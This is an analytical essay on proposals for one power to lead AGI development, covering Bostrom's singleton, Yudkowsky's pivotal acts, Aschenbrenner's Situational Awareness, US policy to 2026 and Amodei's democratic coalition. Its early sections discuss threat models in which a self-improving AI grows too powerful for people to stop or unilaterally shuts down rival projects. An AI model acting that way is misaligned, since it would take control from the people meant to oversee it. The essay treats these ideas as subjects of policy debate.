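# Strategies for a single leading power in AGI, 2024 to 2026: American dominance, democratic coalition and one international project

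## The older argument for a single global decision-maker

Since 2024 several influential writers have argued that one power should build the most advanced artificial intelligence, or at least lead the effort. Some favor the United States, while others propose a coalition of democracies or a single project under many governments. Their opponents would rather have rival powers deter one another, or keep control of the technology spread among many parties. The dispute grew out of older writing, mostly from 2004 to 2019, in which the single power was often a machine rather than a country.

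Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such work. It may follow soon after AGI, because AI research is itself intellectual work. An AI that does it well can help design a better one, which can do the same again, and the result would be what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Helm, who credit the idea to Good's papers from 1959 onwards, describe the standard worry that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals, and that the outcome could be disastrous if those goals differ from human ones. The problem of giving an AI the right goals is called alignment. How fast AI can improve depends partly on compute, the chips and data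 centres that train and run it.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

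Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows many kinds of agency. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom even counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept the same basic values. A singleton doesn't have to run people's lives, and he pictures a superintelligent one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is hardly noticed by the people living under it. A world government in the ordinary sense is only one possible kind, and it might not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

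All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Arms races are the clearest example. Bostrom adds a wasteful race to colonise space, and evolutionary pressures that might slowly eliminate what people value. He also lists extreme inequality, as when a single state or small elite reaches superintelligence first and uses it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. He concedes that this too might end in a singleton, but says one set up beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly. This last problem matters here because some later writers recommend that a single state hold a decisive lead.

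A serious argument against a singleton is, in Bostrom's words, that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a state ruins its economy today, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can use better-run neighbours as a model. A bad singleton would lack these checks because it would have no neighbours. Creating a singleton by force while other agencies still had significant power would bring further dangers.

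### Decisive strategic advantage

The most discussed route to a singleton is a technological lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 19 per cent better than the runner-up's, and the runner-up can catch up by copying, buying or stealing technology. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times better. *The polarity problem*, a later philosophical work, argues more generally that we should expect a single dominant system (a unipolar outcome) if the first power-seeking AGI gains power quickly compared to the lag before the next one appears. Otherwise,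 several systems remain that can check one another (a multipolar outcome).

A power that has the advantage may not use it. Bostrom's test case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep it. The United States instead offered the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto in nuclear matters. Stalin saw that other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, so he refused, and no singleton formed.

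Bostrom gives several reasons why people tend to hold back in such a position. A state will not usually stake all its territory on a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Leaders are unsure what would follow from an unprecedented and irreversible step. Conspirators have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can dispossess the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then turn on the remaining twenty-five. Conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive. A superintelligent AI acting as one agent might face few of these restraints. Technological superiority would also make conquest less destructive for anyone who attempted it, and Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without killing a single person.

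This reasoning is much stronger for an AI than for a government that owns one. The government would benefit from the lower costs, but it would still have cautious officials, internal rivals and doubts about what comes next.

The speed assumption was challenged early, in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of KatjaGrace's reading group on the book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive, and would command only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive. He accepted that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. For example, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if its assets suddenly became the ones that mattered.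 Without such a change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

### Yudkowsky's plans for the first powerful AI

Ten years before *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) described what a winning project ought to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes a team that solves the technical problems of safe, self-improving AI, launches a superintelligence before anyone else builds an unsafe self-improving one, and then needs a task to give it.

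Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out the same thing for humanity as a whole: "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes cohere and leave options open where they do not. It would not simply follow the majority, since a strong and settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one among 60 per cent. If humanity on reflection would want some other arrangement, the AI should replace itself with that or shut down.

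The proposal has a political aim as well as a technical one. Yudkowsky insists that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give to an atheist American building a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The best they can do is tell him to distrust his present convictions and consult what all of humanity would want on reflection, and the same advice then applies to them. If every project reasons this way, it matters much less which one finishes first.

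Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is a large "if". Someone still has to choose the method of extrapolation, and "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He was unsure whether the plan would need a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and gives a single yes or no. He also said he might scrap the whole plan within a year.

One of his later ideas gives the machine a far smaller job. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This deliberately strict definition excludes curing cancer, because somebody could still build a superintelligence afterwards that destroys everything. An AI with a limited range of tasks might qualify by preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, if only for a time. Or it might copy fifty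 researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, to give them time to work on alignment. The entry lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argues that this is a job for an AI rather than for diplomacy because a few cooperating projects could not keep AGI out of other hands for long. Within months or a couple of years, he says, some other group would build one that kills everybody. In his view, a few major governments could not stop that either, unless they were ready to fight nuclear wars over it.

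The term "pivotal act" dates from 2015 but spread only after 2020, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. Used loosely, it came to mean mainly a single team using safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the arguments for this plan are flawed and that institutions harm themselves by advocating it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that the world may need a change on that scale, but argues that a process spread over many actors would be safer than one laboratory planning to make the change alone, given how other labs and militaries would react.

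### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's other argument for global authority doesn't require AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, a few hundred malicious or deranged people could have destroyed a few hundred cities.

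The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

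One kind of vulnerability, which Bostrom calls "safe first strike", bears directly on rivalry between great powers. It arises when a technology strongly rewards whichever side attacks first, and he names AI among the fields that might produce such a technology. Good policing at home doesn't help, because the danger comes from the states themselves. An effective global authority could forbid the technology's destructive use and send inspectors, but Bostrom doubts that states would improvise one in time. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

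Bostrom makes only a limited case for a singleton. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He largely leaves out the dangers of surveillance and world government, and he gives no overall verdict. The authority he describes would only have to settle the disputes on which civilization depends, a narrower power than control over taxes and territory. It could come from strong multilateral institutions or from one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. On that point, the article is compatible with nearly every strategy that followed.

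### Four premises

Taken together, these texts contain four separate claims.

| Premise | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | One project can get decisively ahead | Progress is gradual, or rivals copy and steal fast enough to keep up |
| Permanence | The leader can stay there | Others catch up, or the leader loses its grip from within |
| Need | Some problems require a single decision-maker | Separate powers manage to solve them by agreement |
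| Trust | People can get the holder to use its power well | Nobody can vouch for the AI's goals, or for whoever commands it |

None of the claims about advantage, permanence, need and trust implies another. The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, is the closest historical example of advantage without permanence. A singleton could also become permanent without anyone winning a race. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind-control technologies might make one perpetually stable, and that would apply to a federation created by treaty as much as to a conqueror. A reader persuaded by Bostrom's urn argument can accept the need for a single authority and still doubt that any AI project will outrun the rest. That need is also no reason to trust whoever seeks the role, since there may be no candidate fit for it.

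The premises also support two different conclusions, a prediction that a singleton will arise and a judgement that one should. Bostrom separated the two in 2005. He thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, but he insisted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The premises about advantage and permanence bear mostly on the prediction, and the one about trust mostly on the judgement. The premise about need bears on both, since Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow if coordination problems became more pressing. Someone who accepts the prediction but distrusts everyone likely to hold that power has a reason to slow the leader down. Moving from "somebody will dominate" to "then it had better be us" relies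 on the premise about trust, and on the attempt not provoking the race it is supposed to win.

The early writers mostly asked which AI would win, because they pictured one project whose machine would pull away from the rest. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* records what had become a common objection, that growth would be continuous and spread over many projects, and that coalitions would form against any frontrunner. In that case a decisive lead, if it came at all, would probably depend on pooling compute, guarding secrets and holding allies together, which are things states do. The winner's identity also matters more if the AI obeys its owner, because it will then pursue the owner's aims. Yudkowsky had hoped to make the builder's identity almost irrelevant by having the machine give everyone's wishes equal standing. When Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote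 in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would confer "a decisive economic and military advantage", the contenders were therefore countries, with the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats that phrase as equivalent to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the research group Forethought has argued that the first AGI project could itself become a world government.

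## The case for decisive American dominance

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for American leadership in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he reduced his position, which he named "AGI realism", to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He thinks calls for an indefinite pause are naive, and that accelerationists who dismiss the risks don't really believe in AGI. He also mentions a leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia that had done very well, so he had a financial interest in the growth he was predicting.

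He argues in four steps that AI will learn to do AI research, that the resulting superintelligence will bring decisive military power, that a comfortable American lead would allow time to make the superintelligence safe, and that only a government-led project can keep that lead. He presents the last step mainly as a forecast.

### AI that does AI research

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness (*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*) that AI could change a great deal even if it still does some things badly, such as handling objects or running a biology laboratory, because it has to master only one job at first, AI research. AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on computers. He thought AI could match the best of them by the end of 2027. A leading lab had a few hundred such people, but with the chips he expected by then, AI companies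 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million, soon at ten or more times human speed.

Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient every year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make that decade's progress in a year or less, so roughly a million times more effort would make progress only ten times as fast.

Compute accounts for most of the difference, because all those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner thinks they could still get ten times as much out of each chip, by spending the equivalent of years checking code before running it and by testing ideas on small models. His friend James Bradbury objected that at least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner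 replies that most of them worked on other subjects and didn't know what the labs knew. That may explain why academics contribute so little, but it doesn't settle how far extra thinking can replace extra chips.

He also offers some rough arithmetic in response to the worry that ideas get harder to find. At the recent rate, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading lab has grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain lets the lab run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, progress sustains itself. He attributes the past gains to people, but the labs' stock of chips also grew over those years and may account for much of the improvement.

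Allowing for delays, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, more than 3 a year later, and 10 or more by 2028 or 2029. Companies have begun to work towards this acceleration. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the researcher Lilian Weng went to OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue the same goal.

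### What a lead would buy

Superintelligent systems would soon do weapons research, and might make decades of progress in a few years. Aschenbrenner illustrates a gap of that size with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

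Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to argue that the advantage would extend to defeating a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Much of his case depends on this step, because a leading power that still feared retaliation could not dictate terms to anyone. He lists plausible technologies but doesn't work out how any of them would perform.

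He did not think the United States was safely ahead. He wrote that China could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods and build power stations faster than the United States could. Security at American labs was, in his view, so weak that Chinese spies might steal the algorithms, or even a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. With stolen weights, China could start an intelligence explosion of its own.

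A Chinese victory alarms him because a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He says his concern goes beyond American values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants societies to remain able to correct their mistakes.

The lead also matters for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or move a large share of its compute to alignment, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race on. He thinks an AI treaty, another possible way to gain that time, would be unstable. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little. If a few months of secret work could bring overwhelming superiority, each side would be too tempted to cheat and too afraid that the other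 already was.

### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the government's change of course to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the danger and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. He imagines contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, so researchers would not have to become government employees. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

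He thinks security alone would justify this, because only a state can vet and monitor staff, guard data centres and draw on intelligence agencies to keep out the best Chinese spies. He also doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thinks such a person might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Competing companies would also find it hard to slow down together. He admits he isn't confident the government would be competent, only that startups would be worse.

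He gives allies a real but secondary part. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapon against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring their industry. He says the allies would also provide checks and balances, though the data centres would all be in the United States. The precedent is not very reassuring for them, because Congress ended most of the nuclear collaboration with Britain in 1946.

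Countries outside the American-led group would get an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The group would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that accept. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous applications. China would get its offer later, once it was clear that the United States would win, with a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would keep Beijing from a last desperate attack.

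### From essay to policy

The idea reached Congress five months later through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which many writers would call superintelligence. It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defense secretary give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues. The commissioners approved their report unanimously, as their chairman noted in Cleveland (2024), *Opening Statement of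 Robin Cleveland*. They offered no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. The recommendation also does not mention slowing down for safety or offering rivals a deal, which Aschenbrenner thought were the purposes of a lead.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on what it describes as 12 months of study, covers the practical side. It says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and warns that a secure national project would be hard to set up. Merging the labs would at first bring any spies into the project along with everyone else.

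In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent the incoming president *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo on how to ensure American "domination" of AGI. The group points to two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI, and complains that the United States has no named national programme. It wants several "moonshots" at once, arguing that AGI isn't purely a contest of hardware and that the country can afford more than one attempt. The memo proposes that a general run an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and that the National Security Council prepare options to destroy or delay hostile AGI systems. It lists whether to nationalise AI companies only as an issue to clarify.

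The Trump administration has also talked of dominance, but its programmes are more conventional. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. These include removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, helping companies sell complete packages of American chips and software to allies, and testing leading models for national-security risks. The plan also favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is in tension with Aschenbrenner's fear of stolen weights, though he expected older open models to remain useful.

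Four months later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where AI models will propose and test hypotheses in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem.

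| Document | Force and money | Is AGI the goal? | One project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | Advice to Congress, no budget | Yes | Yes, with many companies under contract |
| Special Competitive Studies Project memo, January 2025 | Advice to the president, no budget | Yes | No, several in parallel |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy for federal agencies, no appropriation | No, commercial and technological leadership | No |
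| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Binding order to the Energy Department, no appropriation | No, scientific discovery | One scientific platform, while private labs continue separately |

### Washington in late 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political prescriptions had not been followed. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had formed no coordinated coalition, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027 or later.

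Staying ahead of China has support in both parties, according to Quaggin's (2026) report on a June congressional hearing, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Later that month, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks warned that China was eroding America's lead, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*. By November, some in Congress were worried about market share. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warned that Chinese open-weight models had already spread across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the AI "tech stack" alongside data, commodities and undersea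 competition.

American policy in late 2026 is to win in AI through private companies, while the government clears obstacles for them and restricts some exports. No public law or order commits the government to a single AGI project. A secret one is conceivable, since even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, but spending on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide. The loosening of export controls also shows that commercial dominance and a safe lead are different goals, because selling more chips abroad helps American companies but may also help a rival catch up.

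### American security and everyone else's

Aschenbrenner tends to assume that what makes the United States secure will make the world secure. Critics of AGI realism, many of whom draw on international relations research, dispute this. Other governments may see an American lead as a threat and arm or ally themselves against it. The lead he describes is particularly threatening because it includes the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. A government that expects the United States to gain this ability has a reason to strike before the United States has it. Aschenbrenner writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

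The critics also doubt that superiority would make other countries obey the United States. At the height of its power in the 1990s, the United States could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. It had every technological advantage in Afghanistan, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Governments fight most wars with only a fraction of their strength, because the objective isn't worth more to them. If the United States alienated its allies during the race to AGI, military threats might be its only remaining way to enforce AI safety on the rest of the world.

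The Cold War is not a very reassuring model either. If the risk of catastrophe had been 1 per cent a year, it would have added up to about 63 per cent over a century. Aschenbrenner agrees that the world survived partly by luck, which is one reason he wants a commanding lead and a short period of danger. His best reply to the critics is that the alternative may be worse. In a close race, both sides would get the same terrible weapons with no time to test the systems that designed them, and if America alone held back, it would give China the lead. Superintelligence might also make force so much easier to use that Afghanistan is a poor guide.

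This is a strong reply if China is making an all-out effort. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, and asked Americans to assume it would. A highly public American crash programme is one of the things most likely to wake it up. He also has no good answer about the moment of victory. He would make his offer to Beijing just as the United States was about to be able to disarm China at will, and nothing would then bind an American president to the promise of non-interference. Chinese leaders who doubted that promise would have a strong reason to act while they still could.

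### A technical lead and American values

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, disputes many American politicians' assumption that if the United States wins the technical race, its values will spread along with its products. His main example is the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and decentralised, but which China turned into a tool for surveillance and censorship with American companies' help. He also doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate, and thinks it more likely that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American systems and fill the world. He adds that some of those American systems may weaken democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation. He wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

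The House Homeland Security Committee's report gives him some support, since it describes Chinese models winning customers in the United States. It also supports Aschenbrenner, because the chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

Drexel's objection is stronger against politicians' speeches than against *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wants to stop a dictatorship from getting superintelligence first and then to enforce a few safety rules. A sufficiently powerful United States could do both even if half the world used Chinese chatbots. Drexel partly agrees. He calls the Manhattan Project indispensable because an enemy getting the bomb first would have been catastrophic. But he disagrees about what should come afterwards, because the American nuclear monopoly was so brief and he thinks diplomacy contributed more to the eventual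 American victory in the Cold War than nuclear superiority did.

### Can dominance be temporary and benign?

AGI realism depends more on the premise of advantage than on the other three premises behind the older argument. If a lead of months or a few years isn't decisive, there is much less reason to hurry or to rule out a treaty. Aschenbrenner also keeps a reduced form of the premise of need. He thinks one power has to stop others from building superintelligence unsafely or turning it into new weapons, but he expects a competitive private economy to develop the civilian uses once the emergency is over.

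Aschenbrenner is less clear about whether this dominance would be permanent. He describes the great danger as temporary, after which rivals would be left alone and share in the benefits. But those rivals would still have to forgo superintelligence projects of their own, and someone would have to remain strong enough to stop them. A country that could stop every rival would come close to Bostrom's singleton, however lightly it ruled. Its dominance would be temporary only if the ban lapsed or other countries began to share in enforcing it, and he sets out no procedure for either.

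He says that American military power underwrote the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and that this is "the only path that's been shown to work". But the American nuclear monopoly didn't get the Baruch plan accepted, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and had helped to negotiate the text. Drexel likewise attributes the nuclear agreements to both sides' recognition that stopping the spread of the weapons was in their interest.

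Aschenbrenner differs most from the older writers in what he trusts. They worried mainly about the machine's goals. He considers that problem unsolved but manageable, and relies on the American constitution to restrain the people in charge. He counts generals' refusal to follow illegal orders among the proven safeguards. But he fears robotic armies in a dictator's hands because they never refuse orders, and an American president would command the same kind of army. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, which would help in choosing them but would do little to restrain a president whom the machines obeyed. He acknowledges that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances would work.

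## The case for a coalition of democracies in the lead

Aschenbrenner wanted allies mainly as suppliers and junior partners. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives them a larger role. Since October 2024 he has argued that democracies should take the lead in AI together, then draw in other countries by rewarding those that join and putting those that stay out at a disadvantage. He has restated the plan several times, and in September 2026 he changed it substantially by calling for the democracies to slow down as well as stay ahead.

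The plan depends on how capable he expects the technology to become. By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away.

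### The entente strategy

Amodei first described the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. He was confident that AI would improve medicine, but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. He called his answer an "entente strategy", after a paper that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was preparing. It isn't clear whether RAND published that paper, and the debate has been about Amodei's version.

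The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it. Under the plan, the democracies secure their supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives them a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which they use to build military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support their strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. In the best case, the result is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

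Much of this resembles Aschenbrenner's plan, including the comparison with Atoms for Peace. The practical argument for a coalition is that no country controls the chip supply chain alone. The most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and most of the leading chips come from Taiwan. An American embargo that the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese ignored would soon fail. Because the United States needs their cooperation, these partners can ask for something in return, which gives them more influence than allies would have under Aschenbrenner's plan.

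Anthropic made the same case to governments. In their Wall Street Journal op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (January 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, urged the incoming administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". After the Paris AI summit that winter, Anthropic complained that the need for democracies to keep the lead had received too little attention. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

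### Containing dictatorships

Amodei made the fullest argument for why democracies must lead in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears that machines would obey orders that people refuse. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI that read all electronic communications could list everyone who disagreed with the government, and personalised propaganda could wear down resistance over years. A state with such tools might be impossible to overthrow from within, and it might conquer every other country if none had comparable AI.

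Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's doubt that nuclear weapons would prevent this. AI might attack the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to retaliate. Better defences, such as drones to fight drones, would require AI about as good as the attacker's. He also worries that an intelligence explosion would widen the leader's advantage.

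Even a balance of power would not satisfy him, because several states could deter one another with AI while each repressed its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore has reason to want democracies to predominate even if world conquest turns out to be impossible. People who would settle for mutual deterrence have to answer this argument.

His main recommendation is to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He compares the argument that such sales help America "win" to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and he expects those years to be the critical ones. A dominant coalition could then contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and democratic intelligence services could weaken them from inside. The offer to share benefits is much less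 prominent here than it was in 2024. He says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons because dictators don't want mass bioterrorism either.

He had also become more wary of his own side. He ranks democracies with strong AI industries second among those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such an army directly. These proposals address a problem that Aschenbrenner left open.

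Amodei explains less clearly how containment would work. Denying China chips may delay its AI but would not stop it from using the AI it has against its own people, and the coalition could hardly use force against a nuclear power to prevent this. He also mentions the stronger position that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders could easily read that as a plan to remove them.

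### Six goals and full sovereignty

By spring 2026 Anthropic was presenting the choice as urgent. That May it published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI models. In the other, China is close behind because American policymakers failed to tighten controls or even loosened them.

The following month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* developed the strategy into something closer to the outline of an alliance, with six goals for the coalition. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

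| Goal | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries |
| Risks | Adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and track misuse together |
| Benefits | Spread AI's economic gains, for example by harmonising drug approval, and help developing countries use it |
| Defence | Produce enough AI-led cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power, and share intelligence |
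| Repression | Reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards for civil liberties |
| Economy | Coordinate support if AI causes unemployment that spreads across borders |

Two of these differ noticeably from the 2024 plan. The coalition would now regulate its own AI. Amodei wants each country to test its most powerful models roughly as aviation authorities test aircraft, with the power to block unsafe ones, and the coalition to make their rules compatible. He had previously asked mainly for transparency.

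Membership is also less restrictive. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". A monarchy that accepted the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could presumably join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, every country would eventually join. If some governments stayed out, democracies would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete them.

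The promise of full authority is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Members would have to limit what their police and armies do with AI, which is among the most sensitive matters a state decides. Those that refused might lose their supply of chips. Amodei provides no court, vote or other procedure for deciding when a member has broken the rules, so the members that controlled the supply, above all the United States, would probably decide. It is hard to see who would expel the United States if it started using AI for mass surveillance.

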